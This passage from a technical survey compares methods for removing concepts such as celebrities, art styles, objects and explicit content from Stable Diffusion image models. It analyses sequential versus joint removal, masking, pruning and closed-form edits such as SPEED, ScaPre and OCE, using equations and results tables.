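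Lee and colleagues also removed 12 styles one by one from a version of Stable Diffusion, and did the same with 12 objects. The targets mostly stayed gone, but the model soon lost its ability to draw other things. It kept much more of this ability when the researchers restarted from the original weights at each request and removed all the targets so far together, but this requires repeating all the old removals every time.

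Sequential removal moved the weights further from their original values with every request, while joint removal moved them nearly the same distance however many concepts were on the list. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because one joint run for six concepts took 2,100 steps, as many as six sequential removals combined, and still moved the weights much less.

Lee and colleagues link this drift to the damage with an approximate bound. If $L$ is the loss on preserved concepts, $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, and $\delta$ the total weight change, then

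$$|L(\theta_0+\delta)-L(\theta_0)|\lesssim\|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|\,\|\delta\|+\tfrac12\|H\|\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

A small drift therefore keeps the damage small. The bound doesn't imply that a large drift does harm, since the weights could move in directions that don't affect the preserved concepts.

Ordinary training can bring targets back too. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The share of target pictures that a detector recognised rose from 14% to 95% with ESD and from 4% to 39% with MACE, but stayed below 1% with UCE. The researchers also prove, for a simplified linear model, that some of a removed concept returns whenever the new training overlaps with the directions that the removal changed. Because the fine-tuning taught the model new pictures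 rather than removing more concepts, it is only indirect evidence about whether later removals bring targets back.

### Why a fixed mask goes stale

SalUn, a method from 2023, chooses its mask before training. It computes the gradient of the removal loss $L$ at the original weights $\theta_0$ and lets training change only the weights with large gradients:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_0)\right|\ge\gamma,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

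The gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would change the loss, so SalUn picks the weights that affect the loss most at the start, which may not be the ones that affect it most later.

Suppose the loss for a target is $3a^2+b^2$, with weights $a=1$ and $b=2$. The gradients are 6 and 4, so a mask limited to one weight selects $a$. Training brings $a$ to 0 and lowers the loss from 7 to 4. The loss can't go any lower, because the gradient of $a$ is now 0 and the mask blocks changes to $b$. If the mask could switch from $a$ to $b$, training could lower the loss to 0.

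SalUn's mask doesn't make a removal permanent either. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test, the share of targets recognised rose from 36% to 94% after later fine-tuning.

### A mask that moves during training

In *Sculpting Memory*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed masks can't adapt as the network changes, which weakens removal when new requests arrive. (This Li is not the lead author of SPEED.) Their method keeps the share of trainable weights constant but changes which weights are trainable.

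A warm-up phase first adds up each weight's gradients $g$ over many steps:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+g^{(t)},\qquad A^{(0)}=0 .$$

The weights with the largest totals enter the mask $M$. If successive steps push a weight in opposite directions, its gradients cancel and its total stays small. Training then changes only the weights in the mask,

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(M\odot g),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. In the main experiments, training can change half of the cross-attention weights at any one time.

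Every 100 steps, the method drops some weights from the mask and admits the same number from outside, choosing those with the largest accumulated gradients. The share it replaces at step $t$ follows a cosine schedule,

$$\tau(t)=\frac{r_m}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. The share starts at $r_m$, falls to half of that midway through training and reaches zero at the end. The mask can therefore change a lot early on, but settles before training finishes.

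The method's masks don't give each concept its own weights. If each mask covered a random half of the weights, any two would share about a quarter of all the weights, and after ten removals about 999 in every 1,000 weights would have been in at least one mask. Real masks aren't random, but each leaves so many weights trainable that they are bound to overlap, so earlier removals need some other protection.

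### The three losses

That protection comes from the training loss. For each target, a language model picks a parent class as the substitute, such as "fish" for tench or "building" for church. With $c$ for the target's prompt and $c_s$ for the parent's, the three losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_s,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2,$$

$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_s,t)\|^2,$$

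$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\mathrm{prev}}(x_t,c_s,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_s,t)\|^2 .$$

The total is $L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{align}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{reg}}$, and Li and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ around 0.25.

$L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}$ trains the model to make the same prediction for the target's prompt as for the parent's. As written, both predictions come from the model in training, so the loss would be just as low if the model learned to draw a tench whenever it was prompted for a fish. $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ guards against this by training the model on pictures of the parent class with the ordinary diffusion loss.

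$L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ keeps the model close to $\epsilon_{\mathrm{prev}}$, the checkpoint saved after the previous removal, so that earlier removals hold. But the formula contains only parent prompts, so it can keep "fish" stable without measuring what the model now draws for "tench". The previous checkpoint may also contain damage from earlier removals, which this loss would preserve.

### Results on Imagenette

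Li and colleagues removed three, six or all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared the moving mask with a fixed one.

| Classes removed | Targets recognised, moving mask | Targets recognised, fixed mask | Remaining classes recognised, moving mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 14.0% | – | 91.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.5% | none left to test |

On average across ten classes, the moving mask roughly halved the share of targets that survived removal, but the results varied widely by class. A classifier still recognised the garbage truck in 41% of pictures, the church in 17% and the tench in only 1%.

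How often the mask changes also matters. With ten classes, residual accuracy was 8.4% when the mask changed every 100 steps, 12.0% when it changed every 50, and 12.5% when it changed every 400. Li and colleagues seem to have tuned this and other settings on the same ten classes, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

They also varied which layers the mask covered, each time leaving half of the weights trainable:

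| Layers covered | Targets recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Key and value matrices only | 20.9% | 27.04 |
| All cross-attention weights | 8.4% | 26.43 |
| Whole image network | 0.1% | 19.91 |

Spreading the mask over the whole network removes nearly everything, but the pictures no longer match their prompts. Their CLIP score is below the 22.52 of ESD-u, whose pictures Li and colleagues describe as meaningless noisy backgrounds.

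The test stops at ten classes, and other researchers' longer tests give a less favourable picture of the method.

### Switching weights off without training

*Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights that a concept uses and sets them to zero, without training the model. The paper calls these "neurons", but each one is a single weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$.

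The method runs the original model and gives each weight the score

$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|\cdot|\cos(X_j,Y_i)|,$$

where $X_j$ is the activity of the input and $Y_i$ that of the output. A weight scores high if it is large, its input is strong and the two activities follow a similar pattern.

To find out which weights respond to a golf ball, the method compares the scores for "a golf ball on the table" with those for "a table". With $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ for the average scores with and without the golf ball, and $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation without it, the weight's sensitivity is

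$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b).$$

Subtracting $\sigma_b$ filters out weights whose scores vary a lot anyway. Ten sample pictures per concept are enough, and even one works nearly as well.

The method then combines two measures over the time steps, the weight's average sensitivity and how often it ranks among the most sensitive in its layer. A weight enters the concept's mask only if it ranks near the top both in the whole layer and among the weights that feed the same output. The cutoff is the top 0.7% for seven of the Imagenette classes, but Deng and colleagues raise it to 3% for the parachute, golf ball and gas pump, which are harder to remove. The method needs no training, but somebody still has to find out which concepts are difficult.

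Finally, the method merges the masks. If $C$ is the number of targets and $s_{ij}$ the number of masks that contain a weight, it switches the weight off when

$$0<s_{ij}<\lceil\alpha C\rceil .$$

With ten target objects and $\alpha=0.6$, it spares any weight that at least six of them use, on the assumption that such a weight helps draw pictures in general.

Deng and colleagues found that pruning worked best on the second matrix of the feed-forward layers, which process each patch of the image separately. This left 1.9% of the targets recognisable, compared with 38.9% when they pruned the key matrices of the cross-attention layers and 73.4% when they pruned the value matrices.

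### Objects, styles and explicit content

Deng and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of concept. They removed all the targets in a list together each time.

| Targets | Measure | Before | After | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Imagenette objects | Pictures with a recognisable target | 90.3% | 1.9% | 31.42 → 29.56 |
| 5 painters' styles | CLIP score for the artist's prompts | 42.10 | 27.45 | 31.34 → 30.56 |
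| Explicit content | Exposed body parts detected | 743 | 32 | 31.34 → 31.18 |

The result for explicit content is the strongest because the removal hardly affected ordinary pictures. Sculpting Memory left 47 exposed body parts in images from the same prompts. Removing the ten objects damaged ordinary pictures more, and the edited model's CLIP score fell by almost two points.

Damage to related concepts is harder to judge. When Deng and colleagues removed five Imagenette classes and kept the other five, a classifier recognised the removed classes in 2.1% of pictures and the preserved classes in 76.7%. The unedited model averaged 94.3% on the same five preserved classes in the ten-class test, which suggests a considerable loss. But no method scored above about 78% for preservation, even those that left most of their targets intact, so part of the gap may come from the test.

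The evidence for styles is weaker. Deng and colleagues report a success rate of 83.4%, but they count a removal as a success whenever the edited picture has a lower CLIP score than the original, however small the difference. Random changes to the pictures might pass this test about half the time.

### What happens when many masks overlap?

Deng and colleagues count 207,571 concept-sensitive weights for the ten objects. About a fifth of them, 42,562, are sensitive to at least two objects, and 1,348 are sensitive to six or more.

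Those 1,348 weights have a disproportionately large effect. When the researchers switched off every weight in any mask, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.42 to 28.32. Sparing the 1,348 raised the score to 29.46, while residual accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 1.9%. Lowering the threshold from six objects to four spared more weights, but this raised the CLIP score only slightly further, to 29.78, while residual accuracy rose to 5.2%.

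The rule counts only how many *targets* use a weight, so it would switch off a weight that one target and a thousand preserved concepts depend on. Whether the method spares a weight also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose a weight helps to draw every face. If the list contains 100 celebrities, all 100 masks include the weight, so with $\alpha=0.6$ the method spares it. If the list contains 50 celebrities and 50 objects, only 50 masks include it. This is below the threshold of 60, so the method would switch it off and might damage every face the model draws.

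New requests could also partly undo earlier removals. The masks come from the original model, so a developer who kept them could add new ones and merge the whole set again without compounding earlier damage. But each merge might change which weights the method spares. If five of ten targets use a weight, the method switches it off. If seven of the next ten targets also use it, the count reaches 12 out of 20 and the method switches it back on, which could partly restore the first five targets. Deng and colleagues did not test sequential removal.

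They extended the object list to 50 ImageNet classes. As the list grew, forgetting improved but ordinary pictures got worse, and they judged quality acceptable only up to 45 objects. They expect that removing hundreds of concepts would require switching off more weights and would degrade the pictures, and they suggest adding fine-tuning to repair the damage. Each concept takes only about 11 seconds to process, so computing time is not the obstacle.

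### Ten removals in a row

Lee and colleagues looked for ways to reduce drift in existing methods. One was to train only the weights that matter most for each new target, much like a mask that moves with each request. Others were to penalise large weight changes, or to train each removal separately and merge the resulting models. All of them helped, but concepts similar to the targets remained harder to preserve than unrelated ones.

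To protect similar concepts, the researchers put their text embeddings into the columns of a matrix $C$ and removed those directions from the training gradient $g$:

$$g'=\left(I-C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\right)g .$$

A step along $g'$ leaves the keys and values for the listed concepts unchanged. For styles and objects, this preserved similar concepts better than the other options. Lee and colleagues recommend combining it with the per-request mask.

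In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), George, Murata and colleagues compared several methods over ten removals from Stable Diffusion v1.5. The targets included Pikachu, Brad Pitt, Van Gogh's style and bananas, and the results were averaged over five random orders. The table includes DUGE, a method from *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) that is meant to keep the model close to its previous version at each step. A vision-language model judged the pictures. Each cell gives the results after 1, 5 and 10 removals.

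| Method | Targets successfully removed | Related concepts preserved | Other concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 99%, 94%, 97% | 69%, 6%, 3% | 83%, 3%, 2% |
| Concept Ablation | 95%, 89%, 90% | 73%, 58%, 34% | 84%, 64%, 34% |
| Sculpting Memory | 96%, 64%, 73% | 70%, 72%, 58% | 84%, 78%, 67% |
| DUGE | 96%, 69%, 74% | 70%, 73%, 62% | 85%, 80%, 73% |
| Gradient projection | 99%, 86%, 83% | 68%, 69%, 61% | 85%, 78%, 71% |
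| LACU | 99%, 89%, 90% | 84%, 80%, 72% | 89%, 87%, 87% |

MACE can remove 100 celebrities at once, but here it ruined the model after five separate removals. Sculpting Memory and DUGE preserved much more, but over a quarter of their removals had failed by the end. The averages don't show whether earlier targets returned or later removals never worked.

LACU, George and colleagues' own method, chooses a separate substitute for each prompt. For "an Apple logo engraved on a silver laptop lid" it might choose a tech company's logo, and for a sliced apple on a cutting board it might choose a sliced red fruit. It picks the candidate for which the current model's predicted noise is closest to its prediction for the original prompt, so that training has to change as little as possible. It uses the same measure to find the target's ten nearest neighbours, and keeps training the model to draw them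 as before. With fixed substitutes, only 41% of related concepts survived ten removals.

A fixed substitute can also become a removal target later. For example, a developer who replaced Grumpy Cat with "cat" would have a problem if someone then asked to remove cats. LACU avoids this by reselecting the substitute at every step. But each removal takes about an hour on three H100 chips, and George and colleagues say that scaling to hundreds or thousands of removals remains an open challenge.

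### A hundred removals in a row

Wu and colleagues use a much longer sequence of 100 celebrities. Their repaired closed-form edit, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED, which confines each edit to directions that the preserved concepts don't use. First, since all the celebrities share the substitute "person", no edit may change the output for that word. This means that every edit must satisfy $\Delta_i e^*=0$, where $e^*$ is the word's embedding. Second, if past edits affect the current target too strongly, CEASE removes those edits' main output directions from the new edit so that the changes don't pile up.

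| Method | Targets recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.26 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

After 100 edits with CEASE, Wu and colleagues could still generate recognisable pictures of most preserved celebrities, but of few removed ones. Most of the improvement over SPEED came from protecting the word "person", which alone raised the recognition of preserved celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%.

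Sculpting Memory failed this test, though its CLIP score hardly shows it. The model could still draw ordinary scenes but had lost almost every celebrity, including those it was supposed to keep. Lee and colleagues also found that the method lost preserved concepts over 12 removals, whereas George and colleagues found that it removed too little. The choice of targets may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' targets were all celebrities, and each of Lee and colleagues' sequences contained only styles or only objects, so the removals probably overlapped more than in George and colleagues' mixed list. Training settings may also have differed.

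These sequences offer less evidence than expected that removed concepts return. Sample pictures in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) also show removed styles staying absent through later removals. But low residual accuracy is weak evidence when a model has forgotten every celebrity. CEASE provides better evidence because the celebrities it was meant to preserve survived while its targets stayed mostly absent.

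CEASE is less reliable outside that test. When Wu and colleagues removed 100 objects and characters from Stable Diffusion v1.4, 11.8% of target pictures remained recognisable. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, which uses a different text encoder, 34.2% of target pictures remained recognisable for celebrities and 47.7% for objects and characters.

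## Can one calculation remove many concepts without collapse?

CEASE removes its 100 celebrities one edit at a time. A developer who knows the whole list in advance would rather solve one equation for all of them, which takes seconds and adds nothing to the model. UCE does this, but it collapses because it minimizes a single sum of squares that trades preservation off against removal. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a similar weakness in fine-tuning and adapter methods, which encourage preservation through extra loss terms but don't enforce it through the structure of the edit.

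### Changing only the free directions

SPEED, the closed-form method from Li and colleagues, does keep the outputs of preserved concepts fixed. With weights $W_0=(1,1)$ and the preserved concept $p=(0,1)$ from the earlier illustration, only the second weight affects $p$, so any change of the form $\Delta=(\delta,0)$ leaves its output at exactly 1. The target to be removed, $e=(0.6,0.8)$, has an output of 1.4. Setting $\delta=-7/3$ brings that output to 0 without changing the output for $p$.

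Suppose we also want to preserve $(0.8,0.6)$. Its output changes by $0.8\,\delta$, so it is unchanged only if $\delta=0$. The two preserved concepts now span both directions, so any edit that removes the target also changes the output for at least one of them.

In a real model, the directions that no preserved concept uses are called the null space. SPEED finds them with a singular value decomposition of $PP^\top$, where the columns of $P$ are the preserved embeddings. If the columns of $U$ are the directions with a singular value of zero, then $N=UU^\top$ projects onto the null space, and

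$$(W_0+\Delta N)\,p_j=W_0\,p_j$$

for every preserved $p_j$, whatever $\Delta$ is. SPEED then chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\|(W_0+\Delta N)e_i-W_0e_i^*\|_2^2+\|\Delta N\|_F^2 .$$

This is what UCE's objective becomes if the weight on preservation grows without limit. Erasing and preserving still conflict, but all the resulting error is now in the targets. In the earlier example with two targets, keeping $p$ at exactly 1 left the targets at −0.35 and 0.59 instead of 0.

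Near neighbours are still a problem too. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, derive a null-space edit without the penalty on size. For one target $e$, it is

$$\Delta=\frac{W_0(e^*-e)\,u^\top}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=Ne .$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the target that lies outside the preserved directions. The shorter $u$ is, the more the weights have to change, so a target close to a preserved concept causes the blow-up described earlier. SPEED limits the blow-up by penalizing large weight changes.

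### Making room in the null space

Each concept added to the preservation list can use up another free direction. Real embeddings also rarely produce singular values of exactly zero, so SPEED needs a cut-off. It treats values below 0.0001 as zero when it removes long lists of celebrities, and values below 0.1 as zero when it removes a few concepts. A higher cut-off leaves more directions free for removal but lets the preserved concepts shift.

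SPEED reduces this trade-off by shortening the list of concepts to preserve. It first computes a trial edit that removes the targets without protecting anything, then measures how far this edit would move each concept on the list. It drops those that would move less than average, since they need little protection.

The method then makes ten variants of each remaining concept by adding noise to its embedding. Ordinary random noise could produce meaningless embeddings, and protecting those would waste some of the free directions. SPEED therefore adds noise only along the direction $W_0$ responds to least, so the variants keep roughly the same meaning. It filters the variants the same way as the original list. A separate constraint fixes the outputs for the start marker and the empty prompt, which affect every picture.

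Li and colleagues tested these additions by removing Van Gogh's style, with a starting list of 1,734 artistic styles to preserve. They used FID to measure how much pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio differed from the original model's.

| Version | Average change in the four other painters |
|---|---|
| Null-space edit alone | 50.4 |
| With the start marker and empty prompt fixed | 48.2 |
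| With the list filtered as well | 38.0 |
| With variants added (full SPEED) | 29.4 |

UCE's average on the same four painters is 44.5, so the null-space edit alone did more damage than the method it was meant to repair, though it also removed somewhat more of Van Gogh. A guarantee for every listed concept offers little protection if the list fills the space and the software has to loosen the cut-off.

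Much of SPEED's advantage also comes from editing only the value matrices. When the researchers edited the keys as well, the average change in the other painters' styles rose from 29.4 to 42.0, while the removal of Van Gogh's style barely improved.

### A hundred celebrities in five seconds

SPEED's main test removes up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and preserves 100 others. The unedited model draws 89.7% of the preserved celebrities recognisably.

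| Method and number of targets | Targets recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, 10 | 1.8% | 89.1% | 3.8 s |
| SPEED, 50 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 4.2 s |
| SPEED, 100 | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 s |
| MACE, 100 | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 s |

With 100 targets, SPEED's harmonic score is 89.6, slightly better than MACE's 87.1, and SPEED is about 350 times faster. SPEED's CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 26.53 to 26.22. RECE, an earlier attempt to improve on UCE, derives new embeddings for a target after each edit and then edits again. This makes removal more aggressive but doesn't solve the problem of scale. After RECE removed 100 celebrities, only 23.7% of the celebrities meant to be preserved were still recognisable.

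As in MACE's test, the 100 preserved celebrities were on the method's own list of concepts to preserve. The test also leaves a large null space. SPEED represents each concept by a single embedding, so 100 names can take up at most 100 of the 768 dimensions. Preserving thousands of varied concepts would be much harder.

Retention fell by four points even with all that room. One likely reason is that a name's embedding changes with the rest of the prompt, while the guarantee covers only the embeddings on the list. Another is that the filter removes some of the celebrities from the list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that linear projections may miss nonlinear interactions between concepts and may not be enough for longer lists or repeated edits. The earlier test supports the concern about repeated edits, since SPEED's retention fell much further after 100 edits in a row.

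### Penalising crowded directions

In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng and colleagues try to control where the edit acts, using two penalties and a correction at the end. Their method, ScaPre, doesn't need a list of concepts to preserve.

The first penalty is

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(WAW^\top\right),\qquad A=\lambda I+S+R,\qquad S=\sum_{k,t}c_{k,t}\,c_{k,t}^\top,$$

where $c_{k,t}$ is the embedding of the $t$-th token in the prompt for target $k$. The matrix $S$ is large in directions that many target embeddings share. The paper presents it as a brake on unstable updates in these crowded directions. But written out, its part of the penalty is

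$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(WSW^\top\right)=\sum_{k,t}\|Wc_{k,t}\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the total squared output for all the target tokens. So $S$ also does the removing, because it pushes these outputs towards zero. This avoids conflicts between targets, since a matrix can send any number of embeddings to zero at once. It doesn't avoid conflicts with preserved concepts that use the same directions.

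The matrix $R$ is meant to help with those. ScaPre stacks the target embeddings, finds their singular values $\sigma_i$, and replaces each with

$$\tilde\sigma_i=\left(1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(\sigma_i)\right)\sigma_i .$$

A singular value of 1 becomes 0.27, while 5 becomes 0.03 and 10 becomes 0.0005. $R$ therefore adds a small penalty in directions that belong to one or a few targets, and almost none where many targets overlap. If the overlap contains what all dogs have in common, a smaller penalty there should help the dogs the model is supposed to keep. But $S$ still applies its full penalty in the same directions, so $R$ can only slightly change the relative penalties.

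### Finding the informative channels

The second penalty concerns the rows of $W$. Each row produces one number of the output, called a channel, and ScaPre measures how well each channel distinguishes target prompts from neutral ones. It marks a channel as on ($z=1$) when its activity exceeds a threshold and off ($z=0$) otherwise. With $y=1$ for a target prompt and $y=0$ for a neutral one, the score of channel $i$ is the mutual information

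$$\mathrm{MI}_i=\sum_{z,y}f_{zy}\,\log\frac{f_{zy}}{f_z\,f_y} ,$$

where $f_{zy}$ is the share of prompts with a given combination of $z$ and $y$ for that channel, and $f_z$ and $f_y$ are the shares for each value on its own.

With equal numbers of target and neutral prompts, a channel scores $\log 2\approx0.69$ if it is on for every target prompt and off for every neutral one, and zero if it is on for half the prompts of each kind.

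For each channel, ScaPre computes this score separately for each target, keeps the highest, and divides it by the largest score of any channel to get a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. These numbers form the diagonal matrix $B$, and the penalty $\sum_i\alpha_i\|W_i\|^2$ shrinks the rows $W_i$ that carry the most information about the targets. Channels that mostly serve other concepts should change less.

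This protection probably weakens as the list of targets grows. A channel gets a high score if it is informative about just one target, so each new target can expose more channels to the edit.

### One equation with one solution

Leaving out the final correction, Deng and colleagues combine the penalties into

$$BW+WA=V^*C^\top ,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the target embeddings and those of $V^*$ are the outputs that should replace theirs. This type of equation is called a Sylvester equation. To see why it has exactly one solution, rewrite $W$ and the right-hand side in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $A$. With $X$ and $\hat M$ for the rewritten matrices and $a_j$ for the eigenvalues of $A$, the equation splits into separate ones,

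$$(\alpha_i+a_j)\,X_{ij}=\hat M_{ij},\qquad\text{so}\qquad X_{ij}=\frac{\hat M_{ij}}{\alpha_i+a_j} .$$

Every $\alpha_i$ is at least 0 and every $a_j$ is at least $\lambda>0$, so the division is always defined. The solution requires one eigendecomposition of $A$, and the matrices stay the same size however many targets there are.

A unique solution may not be useful. Deng and colleagues write that they often set $V^*$ to zero for complete forgetting, which makes the right-hand side zero and leaves $W=0$ as the only solution. This matrix would erase the targets and everything else, because no word could influence the picture through it. Nonzero replacements don't fix this, since any embedding perpendicular to all the target embeddings would still get an output of zero.

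ScaPre uses the original weights $W_0$ only in the correction step. It compares $W^*W^{*\top}$, computed from the solution $W^*$, with $W_0W_0^\top$. These matrices describe how strong each channel is and how the channels relate to one another. The method moves the first matrix partway towards the second, using a measure called the Bures distance, then looks for the weights closest to $W^*$ that produce the adjusted matrix. This is supposed to undo broad distortion while keeping the removal.

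But the published formula for this step gives zero again if $W^*$ is zero. The working code must therefore include something the equations leave out, perhaps a term that ties $W$ to $W_0$ from the start. Its results are evidence about that code and don't confirm the published derivation.

The correction also can't protect individual concepts by itself. For example, the one-row matrices $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ both give $WW^\top=5$, so the Bures distance between them is zero. Yet replacing one with the other swaps the outputs for the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

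Deng and colleagues switched off one part of ScaPre at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Version | Preserved concepts recognised, 5 targets | Preserved concepts recognised, 50 targets | CLIP score on ordinary captions, 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ScaPre | 85.4% | 72.1% | 29.41 |
| Without $S$ | 83.8% | 63.9% | 28.60 |
| Without $R$ | 82.9% | 62.6% | 28.80 |
| Without the geometry correction | 83.2% | 60.4% | 28.40 |
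| Without the channel scores | 82.6% | 55.2% | 27.61 |

Each part makes little difference with five targets but a large difference with 50, as expected if the parts reduce interference. The channel scores help most. With neither the first penalty nor the geometry correction, residual accuracy fell to zero, but only because the model could no longer make usable pictures.

### From ten objects to fifty

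Objects have been difficult for many of the methods so far, so ScaPre's results on them are its most important evidence. Deng and colleagues removed the ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion v1.5, then a more varied set of 50 ImageNet classes, from tigers to water bottles.

| Targets | Recognised before | Recognised after | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Imagenette classes | 89.9% | 0.8% | 31.43 → 30.43 |
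| 50 ImageNet classes | 87.7% | 3.9% | 31.43 → 29.41 |

For Imagenette, the classifier still found garbage trucks and churches in 4% of pictures and the other eight classes in none. Removal was less complete for the longer list of 50 classes, where the classifier still recognized 19.2% of dining tables and 17.5% of sports cars. That edit took less than 120 seconds on one workstation GPU. FID rose from 13.9 to 17.2, so ordinary pictures got worse but did not collapse.

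These averages don't show the damage to other specific concepts. In the previous table, only 72.1% of preserved concepts were recognisable after 50 removals, down from 85.4% after five. This decline is much steeper than you would expect from the change in CLIP score.

A separate test measures how much removing some classes damages similar ones. It has five groups of five similar classes, with two targets and three preserved classes in each. In one group, ScaPre had to remove golden and Labrador retrievers but keep pugs, German shepherds and Chesapeake Bay retrievers. On average, the classifier recognised targets 5.8% of the time after the edit, down from 83.9%, and preserved classes 76.3% of the time, down from 86.6%.

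The method separated the dogs well. Recognition of Labradors dropped from 80.8% to 5.0%, while recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers fell only from 93.3% to 89.2%. It did worse with balls. Removing soccer balls and volleyballs also reduced recognition of ping-pong balls from 94.2% to 60.8% and of tennis balls from 86.7% to 62.5%.

ScaPre also removed 50 artists' styles. The CLIP score fell from 31.25 to 26.51 on prompts naming those artists, and from 31.43 to 29.95 on ordinary captions. The test didn't include artists whose styles the model should keep. In a test of explicit content on Stable Diffusion v1.4, ScaPre reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 54, while Forget-It-All reached 32 on the same benchmark.

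### Does ScaPre forget five times as many concepts?

Deng and colleagues claim that ScaPre can forget up to five times more concepts than the best competing method "within the limits of acceptable generative quality". They base this on curves of CLIP score and FID for lists of up to 50 concepts. They report that the competing methods quickly fall outside the acceptable range, while ScaPre is still within it at 50. If 50 is ScaPre's limit, a fivefold advantage would mean the best competitor's limit is about ten.

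The factor depends on how much quality loss is acceptable, and the paper gives no number for that. ScaPre loses one CLIP point when it removes ten concepts and two when it removes 50, so a developer who could accept a loss of only one point would have to stop at about ten. Quality alone is also not a sufficient test, because some competing methods kept higher CLIP scores at 50 concepts by leaving most of the targets in place. A fair version of the claim would set limits for image quality, residual accuracy and retention together.

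The comparison also omits SPEED, which Deng and colleagues classify as a single-concept method even though its main test removes 100 celebrities. Their claim of a fivefold lead therefore covers only the methods they tested, on lists of up to 50 concepts, rather than all closed-form edits.

### Rotating the weights instead

SPEED and UCE add something to the original matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply it by a rotation instead. (This Sun is not the lead author of HyperErase.) Their method, OCE, replaces $W_0$ with

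$$W=QW_0,\qquad Q^\top Q=I .$$

The condition on $Q$ also allows reflections. Either way, the outputs for all embeddings keep their lengths and the angles between them.

A small experiment with pictures of cats motivated this choice. Halving all the weights in the key and value matrices hardly changed the cat. Rotating each column of a matrix separately ruined the picture. Applying the same small rotation across the whole layer changed what the model drew but left the quality intact. The researchers conclude that meaning depends on the directions and image quality depends on the angles between them. That is plausible, but sample pictures of one animal are weak evidence for a general rule.

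To find $Q$, one could minimise the same removal and preservation errors as UCE. Since a rotation never changes lengths, the problem reduces to making the rotated outputs point in the desired directions. With the current outputs in the columns of $Y$ and the desired ones in the columns of $Z$, the solution is

$$ZY^\top=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad Q=UV^\top .$$

This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it needs only one singular value decomposition.

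Rotations preserve the distance between any two outputs, so they can't turn two different celebrities into the same generic person. OCE therefore treats the targets' outputs as one subspace and the substitutes' outputs as another, rather than matching targets to substitutes one by one. It penalises rotated targets that line up with directions outside the substitutes' subspace.

This penalty doesn't do quite what the paper describes. For one target whose output direction $g$ is perpendicular to its substitute's, the penalty is $g^\top Qg$, which is lowest when $Qg=-g$. So the ideal edit flips the target's output instead of turning it into the substitute's. A flip could still remove the target, because OCE edits only the key matrices, and image patches that used to match the name would now match it poorly. A flip would also explain why the choice of substitute matters so little. With 100 celebrities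 removed, OCE's harmonic score was 95.5 with "celebrity" as the substitute, 95.3 with "person" and 95.1 with "car".

Sun and colleagues followed SPEED's celebrity test and ran the older methods again.

| Method, 100 targets | Targets recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 95.5 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 93.7 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 91.8 |
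| OCE with one-by-one matching | 7.6% | 91.4% | 91.7 |

The last row suggests that OCE leads mainly because it treats the targets as a group, not because it uses rotation. When targets were matched to substitutes one by one, OCE scored lower than SPEED, which adds a change to the weights in the usual way. OCE's lead of less than two points over SPEED isn't decisive, because the researchers tuned its three settings on this test, and some nearby settings lowered the score to about 93. The preserved celebrities were again on the list that the method protects.

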